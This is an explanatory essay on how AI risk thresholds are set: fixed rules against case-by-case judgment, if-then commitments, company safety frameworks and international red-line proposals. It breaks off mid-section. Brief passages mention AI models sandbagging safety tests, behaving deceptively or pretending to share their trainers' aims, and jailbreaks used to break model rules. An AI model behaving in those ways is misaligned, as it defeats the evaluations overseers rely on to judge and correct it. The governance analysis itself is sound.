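# Fixed Bright Lines or Case-by-Case Judgment: How AI Risk Thresholds Should Be Decided

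## Rules, standards and the parts of an AI threshold

An AI risk threshold marks the point at which a model is dangerous enough to call for a stated response, such as stronger safeguards, a pause in development or a ban. Governments and AI companies have written many thresholds since 2023, and the wording varies widely. California's *SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most advanced AI models, covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how the company manages catastrophic risk, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

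An engineer can check the Californian line by adding up operations, and can do so before training starts because the law also covers developers who intend to use that much computing power. To check Anthropic's threshold, someone has to design tests, run them on a working model and decide whether the help it gave was significant, and two competent biologists could disagree about the same results. However, Anthropic's wording describes what people are afraid of, which a count of operations does not. Lawyers have long debated the same choice as one between rules and standards, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to AI.

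### When somebody settles the content

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the norm is given its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts. A speed limit of 90 km/h is a rule, because the driver knows the limit in advance and a court later needs to establish only the car's speed. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards what speed was reasonable for that road in that weather. The judge therefore has discretion, the freedom to choose among outcomes that the norm permits, while a court applying the 90 km/h limit has hardly any.

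In the traffic case, the legislature, the driver and the judge are separate parties, but under a company's own AI policy, one company may write the norm, build the model and decide whether the norm applies. A judge also rules after the drive is over, whereas a developer usually decides after training a model but before releasing it. In both cases, though, people applying a standard settle its content when they already know the particular case, which for AI means knowing which model is at stake and what would follow from finding it dangerous. Supporters of fixed lines think this knowledge tempts people to bend the standard, while supporters of judgment think it helps them apply the standard well.

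It is easy to slide into using "rule" as another word for "precise". Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, keeps the two apart: how finely a norm distinguishes between cases is one matter, and when it gets that detail is another. A legislature could fix separate speed limits for rain, snow, darkness and heavy lorries, which would make an elaborate rule. A judge applying the reasonable-speed standard might ask only whether the car was going faster than the traffic around it, which is a crude test even though it arrives late. (Kaplow's main interest is in what each form costs to write, to learn and to apply, and that depends heavily on how often the same question comes up.)

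Most norms settle some of their content in advance and the rest when they are applied, so rules and standards are better understood as the ends of a scale. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make this point about AI regulation in *From Principles to Rules*. They put a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" at one end and a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities under a named protocol at the other. They add that the right place on the scale can differ between requirements and change over time. The European Union's AI Act combines a test closer to a standard with one closer to a rule. Under the Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which somebody has to assess with suitable tools and benchmarks, but regulators presume that it has them once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train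 it.

A bright line is a rule precise enough that informed people will agree whether someone has crossed it. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about as bright as any in AI law, but it still took some drafting. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Without that clause, two honest auditors could reach different totals. A number alone does not make a line bright. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, and reasonable people could disagree about what "primarily" means. California's legislators seem to have wanted future definitions to be bright too. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether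 developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

### Lines that miss their purpose

Suppose a regulator wants to keep dangerous models off the market, so it bars every model that scores above 70 on a test of biological knowledge. Five models come up for approval. Suppose also that everyone knows which of them are dangerous, which never happens in practice.

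| Model | Test score | Truly dangerous? | Under the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | No | Allowed | Correct |
| B | 64 | Yes | Allowed | Dangerous model missed |
| C | 68 | No | Allowed | Correct |
| D | 74 | No | Barred | Harmless model barred |
| E | 82 | Yes | Barred | Correct |

The rule is under-inclusive because it misses Model B, which knows little textbook biology but is very good at talking a beginner through laboratory work. It is over-inclusive because it catches Model D, which has memorised the textbooks but is no help with laboratory work. Whether a rule is under- or over-inclusive depends on its purpose, so a rule with a different purpose, such as keeping models with expert-level recall out of schools, might sort the same five models without error.

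If the regulator lowers the line to 60, the rule catches B but also bars C and D, which are harmless. If it raises the line to 75, the rule no longer bars D but still misses B. No line sorts all five models correctly, because B is dangerous and scores lower than two harmless models. The original line at 70 is worse than 75 whatever the regulator's priorities, because both miss B and the line at 70 also bars D. A line at 60 is better than one at 75 if letting one dangerous model through does more harm than barring two harmless ones. A regulator worried about engineered pandemics would probably accept barring far more than two harmless models to stop one dangerous one.

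A standard that simply bars "dangerous models" has no misfit on paper, but a real decision-maker would have to estimate the table's third column, so the fair comparison is between the errors of the line and the errors of the person judging. Kaplow's separation of detail from timing also helps show that the misfit has less to do with fixing the content early than it first appears. The regulator could write a second clause in advance, barring any model above 60 that can also coach a novice through a set laboratory procedure, and this would catch B. A judge who decided later but looked only at the test score would repeat every mistake in the table.

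The test score in this example is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Training compute (the number of operations used in training) is a less direct proxy. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built in such layers can easily stop serving their purpose.

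The paper's account of SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how drafters can choose which error to guard against. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its developer had trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second condition was meant to cover dangerous models that needed less compute. The final version dropped that condition and covered a model only if its training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million. The cost requirement was meant to exclude models that might one day be cheap to train despite using a great deal of compute.

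### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies have written most of the thresholds that describe dangerous abilities. They publish them in frontier safety frameworks, which are plans for testing their most advanced ("frontier") models for severe risks and responding to the results. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company published a framework that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability that call for a response, in nine of the twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed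 six signatories that had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes most such efforts as voluntary. Two legal regimes now refer to them. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The code requires measurable tiers of risk defined by what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 obliges every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenues over $500 million to write, publish and comply with a framework.

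*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover written promises, so a company with a thin document may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

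### The five parts

A threshold has five parts: the danger it describes, the trigger that sets off the response, the measurement that shows whether the trigger has occurred, the person or body that decides, and the consequence. Drafters can fix any of these parts in advance and leave the others open.

California calls the danger "catastrophic risk" and defines it as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Anthropic uses the same phrase in its plain meaning and expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition for its policy.

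Trigger and measurement are easy to confuse, and one of Anthropic's thresholds shows why they need separating. It concerns AI systems that speed up AI research itself, and one way of reaching it is for the rate of AI progress to double. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, progress is ninefold, and doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This numerical trigger is fairly exact, but measuring it is mostly a matter of judgment, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without significant help from AI and then decide whether it is "plausible" that automation caused much of the difference. Anthropic clarified the trigger's definition in April 2026, about five weeks after the new policy took effect, because readers had found the wording unclear. For the weapons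 threshold, neither the trigger nor the measurement is settled. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold.

Who decides matters more when the first three parts of a threshold leave more open to judgment. It matters little who adds up the operations in a training run, but the answer to whether a model's help is "significant" may depend on who is asked. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final determination. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. In the EU, the European Commission can itself decide that a model below the compute line belongs in the systemic-risk category. Stelling and colleagues found that in most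 company frameworks it was unclear who had the final say or a veto.

The last part of a threshold is the consequence. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy attached an automatic consequence to a vague weapons threshold. If a model could significantly help people with basic training to make such weapons, two specified sets of protections "are required". SB 53 does the opposite. Its trigger is exact, but a large developer that crosses it must produce a framework in which it chooses the danger levels and safeguards itself. Stelling and colleagues found open-ended consequences elsewhere too, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to steps as serious as pausing development.

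Decision-makers tend to exercise discretion in whichever part of a threshold is left open. A policy with a vague trigger and an automatic consequence looks strict, but a decision-maker who dislikes the consequence can avoid it by finding that the model has not reached the threshold. Asking which of the five parts the drafters have fixed is therefore usually more informative than asking whether the whole policy is a rule or a standard.

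### Precision is not bindingness

Precision is how little a norm's wording leaves open to dispute, and bindingness is how hard it is for the party subject to the norm to ignore or change it. The two often appear together in discussions of AI policy, where "hard line" can mean either, but a norm can have one without the other.

California's 10²⁶ line is precise and binding. The Department of Technology can recommend a new figure but only the legislature can enact one, and a large developer that fails to publish what the law requires risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. xAI's framework is precise but barely binding. As METR quotes it, the framework sets out "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize", so xAI is free not to use them. Executive Order 14110 was also weakly binding. Its 10²⁶ line was as exact as California's, but the order required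 the Department of Commerce to replace and regularly update the criteria, and a new president could cancel the order alone, as President Trump did in January 2025.

The EU's phrase "high impact capabilities" is vague but binding. Developers cannot change it, and the Commission can apply it to a model that falls below the compute presumption. The loosest standard is in Anthropic's current recommendations for the whole industry, which say developers should make a "strong argument" that their models will not enable catastrophic harm. That wording is open to interpretation, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

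Firm wording is a poor guide to how binding a commitment is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This reads as a firm promise in vague terms. In February 2026 the company replaced that unconditional promise, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer paused alone. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Under the current text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so a handful of people inside the company can release it from its commitments.

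SB 53 raises the cost of doing that slightly. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The developer can still amend the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law thus makes whatever the company has written binding but no more precise, and Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear. An Attorney General could probably prove that a company released a model above a score it had promised not to exceed, but it would be much harder to prove that the company failed to act "as appropriate."

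## The case for criteria fixed in advance

People who want AI thresholds fixed in advance usually mean an if-then commitment. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, specified protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. Karnofsky (2024) explained the idea at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a year after helping METR develop it.

In Karnofsky's main example, the "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. He suggests that the person might have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance could mean above about 10%. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model to users only if determined people would reliably fail to get such advice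 out of it. The developer may also store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

Nobody can test the "if" directly, because that would mean letting novices make real weapons. Karnofsky expects developers to use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and to act when the scores suggest the dangerous ability is near. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

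The case for fixing criteria in this way has four premises:

1. A plan to be careful later tends to collapse when its cost falls due, and outsiders who foresee this will not believe it.
2. People who profit from a release, and who judge its safety against a deadline, lean towards finding it safe.
3. Outsiders can check a fixed line cheaply, so rivals can agree to stop at it together.
4. Developers who know the line early can build safeguards before they need them.

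### 1. Time inconsistency

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave this problem its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best today but will no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, building the defences is better than letting them flood, and a sensible government will do it. People expect this and build the houses. The government is honest, well informed and picks the best action at every step, yet it ends up worse off than if a law had banned the houses. An AI regulator could be in the same position if it threatened to ban a model that hospitals and banks would already depend on by the time it had to decide.

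A developer's promise to pause has the same weakness. In an example with invented figures, a developer promises in January to hold back any model that crosses a certain capability threshold until its safeguards are ready. If people believe the promise, it is worth $800 million to the developer, because cautious customers sign contracts and good researchers want to work there. In September a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and a rival launches something similar. Pausing would now cost the developer $500 million, because customers would leave for the rival. Releasing would cost it $100 million, which is its own share of the expected harm. Most of the harm would fall on other people.

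| Course of action | January | September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, win trust, then pause | +8 | −5 | +3 |
| Promise, win trust, then release | +8 | −1 | +7 |
| Make no promise, then release | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In January, promising and then pausing looks better than making no promise (+3 against −1), so the developer may sincerely intend to pause. By September it already has the 8 points, and pausing would lose it 5 while releasing would lose it only 1, so it releases. But customers can work this out in January, and if they do, they will give the promise no credit. The developer then gets 0 instead of 8, releases in September anyway and finishes at −1, which is 4 points worse than if it had been unable to break its promise.

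Suppose now that breaking the promise carried a penalty of 6. The developer would lose 7 by releasing and 5 by pausing, so it would pause. Customers would know this in advance, and the developer would finish at +3 without incurring the penalty. Any penalty above 4 has this effect. Precommitment is attractive because a developer can gain by giving up an option that it would later want to use.

Critics reply that sensible people change their plans when they learn something new, such as the rival's launch. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, a pause prevents much less harm than it would have done in January. Karnofsky took this seriously enough to suggest an escape clause that would let a company stop honouring its commitments if some developer not bound by them was "close to building more capable models". But a company would have to judge for itself how close its rivals were,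 and in a competitive industry some rival nearly always looks close. A narrower clause could apply only after a rival had released a model that scored above the same line on the same test. That would still be a rule, but the developer in the example would never have promised to pause in the situation it faced in September, and customers would presumably pay less than 8 points for the weaker promise.

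*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to show that people's standards have slipped. Its thought experiment is to imagine what somebody in 2020 would have written down as a reason to stop, such as an AI that behaved deceptively or pretended to share its trainers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and the post concludes that companies should pause now. This is fairly weak evidence for time inconsistency, since nobody made those promises. People may also have learned since 2020 that some of these behaviours are less alarming in a laboratory test than they once sounded.

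### 2. Biased judgment

Companies usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold after they have paid for the training run, when people inside the company are waiting to launch, and the evidence is often ambiguous. Suppose a model is over the threshold, and clearing it would require accepting three favourable readings of the evidence: that a high score reflects memorised answers, that the novices in a trial were unusually able, and that one worrying conversation was a fluke. Impartial reviewers who accepted each reading half the time would clear the model about one time in eight. Honest reviewers who leaned slightly towards release, even without noticing it, and accepted each reading 70% of the time would clear it about one time in three.

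In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, civil society groups objected in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* that AI companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. Karnofsky wanted companies to go first with voluntary commitments, but he did not expect these to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought regulators should eventually hold developers to stricter rules than developers would choose for themselves.

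Someone could accept all of this and still reject fixed lines, because bias is mainly a reason to change the judge. An independent panel with no stake in the launch could weigh all the evidence. Supporters of fixed lines answer that independent bodies also come under pressure, as bank supervisors do when they let a failing bank stay open, and that a panel is harder to pressure when it can cite a number and not only its opinion. This seems right, but it supports adding fixed criteria to an independent panel rather than replacing the panel with them. The civil society groups asked for both a common threshold and an authority to verify it.

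A second difficulty is that a biased company can set its threshold beyond anything it expects to build, or set a sensible threshold and then test half-heartedly. Karnofsky points out that a model may seem to lack an ability in one test and show it once somebody prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it better tools. A company can therefore stay under an exact score by not trying very hard. Setting the threshold early helps a little, because the drafters do not yet know which product it will catch, and outsiders have time to object if it looks too generous. But keeping bias out of the result also requires a rule for how hard testers must try, and preferably testers who do not work for the developer. The September statement likewise calls for auditors to set the scope of the tests and be free to publish what they find.

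### 3. Cheap checks and focal points

In the payoff example, a company that pauses loses 5 points because its rival has launched. If both paused, each might lose only half a point in delayed sales, compared with 1 point if both release. But either company could do better still by launching while the other waited, so neither will wait for long unless it can see that the other is waiting. A line that outsiders can easily check lets them see this. A standard such as "acceptable risk" does not, because each company could honestly believe that it had complied and that its rival had cheated.

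Rivals also need to settle on the same line, and Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining helps explain which lines they are likely to find. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate with each other. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, solutions that people reach because each expects the others to see them too. He thought limits in war often work the same way. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would require them to agree on how much and in what circumstances.

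AI has one clear example of a "no gas" line. In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement, cites this as proof that rivals can agree. The line is an obvious place to stop, but it is hard to check because neither government can easily inspect the other's command systems. An auditor could check California's line of 10²⁶ operations from a company's records, but apart from its being a round number, nothing marks it as the place where everybody should stop. Few lines in AI have been both obvious and checkable, although supporters of fixed lines sometimes write as though an obvious line will also be checkable.

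If-then commitments make agreement easier because, as Karnofsky observes, people who think dangerous models are imminent and people who think they are decades away can sign the same commitment. The first group expects it to produce protections soon, and the second expects it to require little more than some testing.

It is less certain that states could then check on one another. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty built on if-then commitments and argues that, once the most powerful nations had signed, it would be in their interest to verify each other's compliance. That is probably true, but they may not be able to. The Call's organisers want an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.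 Inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile, but to find out what a model can do, they would need access to it and considerable skill. Another of the organisers' precedents, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union secretly went on making biological weapons for years after joining.

One way to make checking easier is to have developers do most of the work. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), puts the onus on developers to demonstrate "convincingly" that they will not cross red lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This is attractive, but someone must still decide whether a demonstration is convincing, and "convincing" is a standard that requires judgment. Two rivals assessing the same argument can again disagree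 in good faith about whether one of them has cheated.

### 4. Time to prepare

Safeguards can take years to build. In 2024 people could still "jailbreak" nearly any language model, using conversational tricks to get it to break its own rules, and nobody knew how to prevent this reliably. Karnofsky argues that an if-then commitment helps a developer plan ahead. If it expects its models to reach the dangerous ability in three years, it knows roughly when it will need restrictions that resist jailbreaks and storage that resists theft, and it can hire accordingly. Test designers also know which ability they are trying to detect.

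Karnofsky had some evidence that setting requirements in advance leads companies to prepare. Anthropic had reported that several teams, including those working on security, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next set of safety measures in time. Anthropic has an interest in reporting good effects of its own policy, but the claim is specific and plausible. Still, it supports bright lines less than it seems to, because Karnofsky himself describes Anthropic's biological threshold of that period as less specific than his own example. The policy was clearer about the protection that would follow, which was security good enough that attackers without a state behind them would be unlikely to steal the weights. Engineers can plan for a definite safeguard even when nobody can say exactly which test result will require it.

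The danger of fixing criteria in advance is preparing for the wrong thing. Karnofsky conceded that many tests and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that risks nobody had yet thought of might matter more. But he argued that some protections are useful against many dangers. Strong security for model weights, for example, helps whether the worry is weapons, hacking or something new.

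However, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, Karnofsky later went to work at Anthropic, came to regard the strategy of specific commitments as a mistake, and argued for ambitious goals instead. If goals prompt the same hiring, a company can get the benefits of planning without binding itself to anything.

### When a company binds itself

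Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released. The plan worked because other people held the ropes and had wax in their ears. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's policy bound it to a mast. Mowshowitz quotes him in discussing how Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic had both made that promise and been responsible for enforcing it, so it could release itself.

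A company might still be able to hold itself to a promise if breaking it cost enough in reputation. Suppose that the developer in the payoff example faces the same situation every year. Keeping its word earns 3 points a year. Breaking it earns 7 this year, a gain of 4, but nobody believes the developer afterwards, so in each later year it makes −1, which is 4 points worse than before. Let δ be the weight that the developer gives to each year compared with the one before it, so that δ = 0.9 means that next year matters 90% as much as this one. The later losses add up to 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ and so on, which equals 4δ/(1 − δ). The developer keeps its promise if

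4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which means δ ≥ ½.

An ordinary company that expects to be in business for decades easily meets this condition. A company that thinks the race to build powerful AI will be over in two years, with most of the rewards going to the winner, may not. For such a company δ is low, because its reputation will be worth little after the race, however it ends. Reputation is therefore likely to restrain companies least at the highest thresholds, where a broken promise would do the most damage.

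The calculation also assumes that outsiders withdraw all their trust from a company that breaks its word. The response to Anthropic suggests that they withdraw only some. Mowshowitz wrote that the company had broken promises people had relied on, and that this made future trust harder to build, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. He also thanked it for announcing the change openly and observed that almost none of its critics thought it should pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka wanted Anthropic to answer for breaking its promise but thought that abandoning an unworkable policy was right. Both follow AI safety closely, and customers, who account for more of the money, may well have cared less.

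A legislature can supply the missing penalty, but in the example it has to exceed 4 points, or $400 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is a hundredth of a point. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, but the fine alone could not hold a developer to an expensive pause. Kydland and Prescott suggested instead making rules slow to change, for instance by having new ones take effect only after two years. Such a delay would stop a company from rewriting its policy in the week when it becomes expensive to follow. SB 53 has no such delay, so a developer can amend its framework first and explain the change afterwards.

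A rule that a company imposes on itself can still help with planning because it gives engineers a target, though the company might later drop it. Publishing the rule lets outsiders notice when the company crosses the line or moves it. This is useful to journalists, but much less so to a rival that has to decide beforehand whether to hold back. A self-imposed rule is less effective at removing bias, because the people whose judgment it is supposed to restrain can amend it and usually run the tests. Removing bias requires someone outside the company to do the measuring, and a law is the most dependable way to give them access. Time inconsistency creates the greatest need for outside enforcement, except where a company expects to depend on its reputation for a long time.

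### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A government can enforce a line against its own companies but has little power over those of a rival state. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, tried to address this by urging governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

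The organisers define a red line as a prohibition that holds in all circumstances, but they endorse no particular one because they think scientists and diplomats should settle the details. Their examples vary in precision. A ban on giving AI nuclear launch authority is fairly bright, but the bans on systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation and on AI that finds and exploits software flaws "systematically" faster than people repair them are not. Somebody would have to decide case by case what those words covered, so several of the proposed red lines are really standards.

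By the end of 2026, the organisers hoped for either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed the lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement in which a group of willing states opened talks on a treaty. Either would only have started the work that the Call wanted governments to finish by then.

Political support for the general idea grew during 2026. In early September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a statement on controlling frontier AI, which 22 leaders endorsed (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments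 together when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Some American companies wanted more international control. *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, from the Greek news site Reporter.gr, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Much like Schelling's "no gas," such a ban would be easy to state and agree on but hard to verify.

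In November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced another declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Ten companies and six countries signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the declaration contained no shared risk limits and that CeSIA thought it lacked teeth. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would be November 2027, almost eleven months after the Call's deadline.

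With about five weeks of 2026 left, no agreement like the one the Call demanded was in sight. Its organisers take some comfort from the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which smaller states and campaigners brought about although the largest military powers refused to join. But states that join a mine ban give up their own mines, whereas most of the states now asking for AI thresholds have few frontier developers to restrain. They could keep a model above the line out of their markets, which would cost its developer money, but they could not stop an American or Chinese company from training it.

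## The case for judgment at the time of decision

Anthropic no longer tries to specify in advance which results would show that a model is dangerous. Under its current policy, staff put the evidence into a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer base their decisions on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a "holistic risk assessment" for choosing which dangers to track and where to put the thresholds. Holistic judgment means weighing all the available evidence without letting any single test decide. For its assessment, OpenAI draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on academics, independent experts and the US government.

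The case for working this way has four premises:

1. No test yet captures the harm that matters, so any precise trigger is a poor proxy.
2. Decision-makers who may look at everything can use evidence that nobody thought to list.
3. When a rule is plainly wrong in a particular case, people ignore it or quietly reinterpret it, and they learn to disregard rules.
4. Treating unlike cases alike is unfair and costly in itself.

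Two American legal scholars worked through arguments like these long before anyone applied them to AI. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, looked for ways around the dilemmas that arise both with rules and without them. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, defended following rules even in some cases where they give the wrong answer.

### 1. Poor proxies

Even the if-then commitments Karnofsky proposed relied on stand-in tests. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or lead it to treat a model as dangerous too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin, because the science of testing was too immature for anyone to know how wide the margin should be.

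Even a numerical threshold can be hard to define. Suppose AI tools make Anthropic's researchers far more productive in a year when chips are scarce, so models improve no faster than before. In July 2026, in response to questions, Anthropic said this would not cross its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, because the trend might continue if other factors kept cancelling the gain. This was its second revision of the definition since February, and the company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

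However, whoever decides later will have the same poor tests. Supporters of judgment answer that several weak tests together can be more accurate than any one of them. If three tests each give the right answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority verdict is right about 78% of the time. But a legislature could write "two out of three" into a rule today. Judgment has an advantage over a rule only where nobody could have specified the useful evidence, or how to weigh it, in advance.

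People may also get less protection from a danger that is hard to measure. OpenAI sets capability thresholds for a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the harm. It puts some other worrying abilities, such as helping someone build a radiological weapon or undermining the model's own safeguards, into "Research Categories". OpenAI studies these and lists "potential" responses, but it has not defined levels of ability for them as it has for hacking or biological weapons. It has therefore postponed thresholds because these dangers are hard to measure, whereas supporters of judgment would have expected it to set vaguer ones.

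### 2. Evidence nobody listed

Suppose a model passes all three tests on a regulator's list. A week before release, a laboratory technician hired by the developer to probe the model discovers that it is very good at working out why an experiment has failed. This skill might matter more than anything on the list, but under a strict rule the regulator has to ignore it. The regulator would also have to ignore user reports and anything the developer learns from how people use the model after a limited release.

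Some of the most useful evidence concerns the tests themselves. OpenAI worries about "sandbagging", a model doing worse in a safety test than it would in real use. A rule that clears every model below a certain score would also clear one that got its low score by sandbagging, but a person who found signs of sandbagging could distrust the score. OpenAI plans to find a test that overcomes the problem, or else to assume that the model's true ability is near the top of the plausible range.

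People who keep evaluating a model may also end up judging it more strictly than they did at first. OpenAI at first thought only that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, the company concluded that the model had reached that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026.

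But the freedom to consider everything includes the freedom to consider bad reasons, such as the convenient readings that a company eager to launch tends to accept. The developer also produces most of the evidence, so it has considerable control over what there is to weigh. Schauer made a related objection to judge-made law, that the case in front of a judge can distort the resulting law if it is not typical of the cases the law will later cover. If the first model to come up for decision is a tutoring assistant from a careful company, officials may form a relaxed idea of what "significant help" means and apply it to the next model.

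Supporters of judgment can reply that outsiders should check how companies weigh the risks. Anthropic wants external reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and good reason to be candid, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But its policy requires a review only in limited circumstances, such as when the company concludes that a model has crossed its AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and says that no well-established organisations exist to do the work. For now, outside review depends on people who mostly don't yet have the experience and standing they would need to be an effective check.

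### 3. Rules that people stop taking seriously

Suppose that Model D in the earlier table is a hospital's diagnostic tool, and that the law bans it because of the line at 70. Officials who think the ban is absurd may decide that somebody ran the test badly, or that the hospital is doing "research" and the law does not apply. Patients keep a useful tool, and people outside the office may not know that the line has in effect moved. But the officials have learned to look for excuses, and the developer of a dangerous model can ask for the same one next year.

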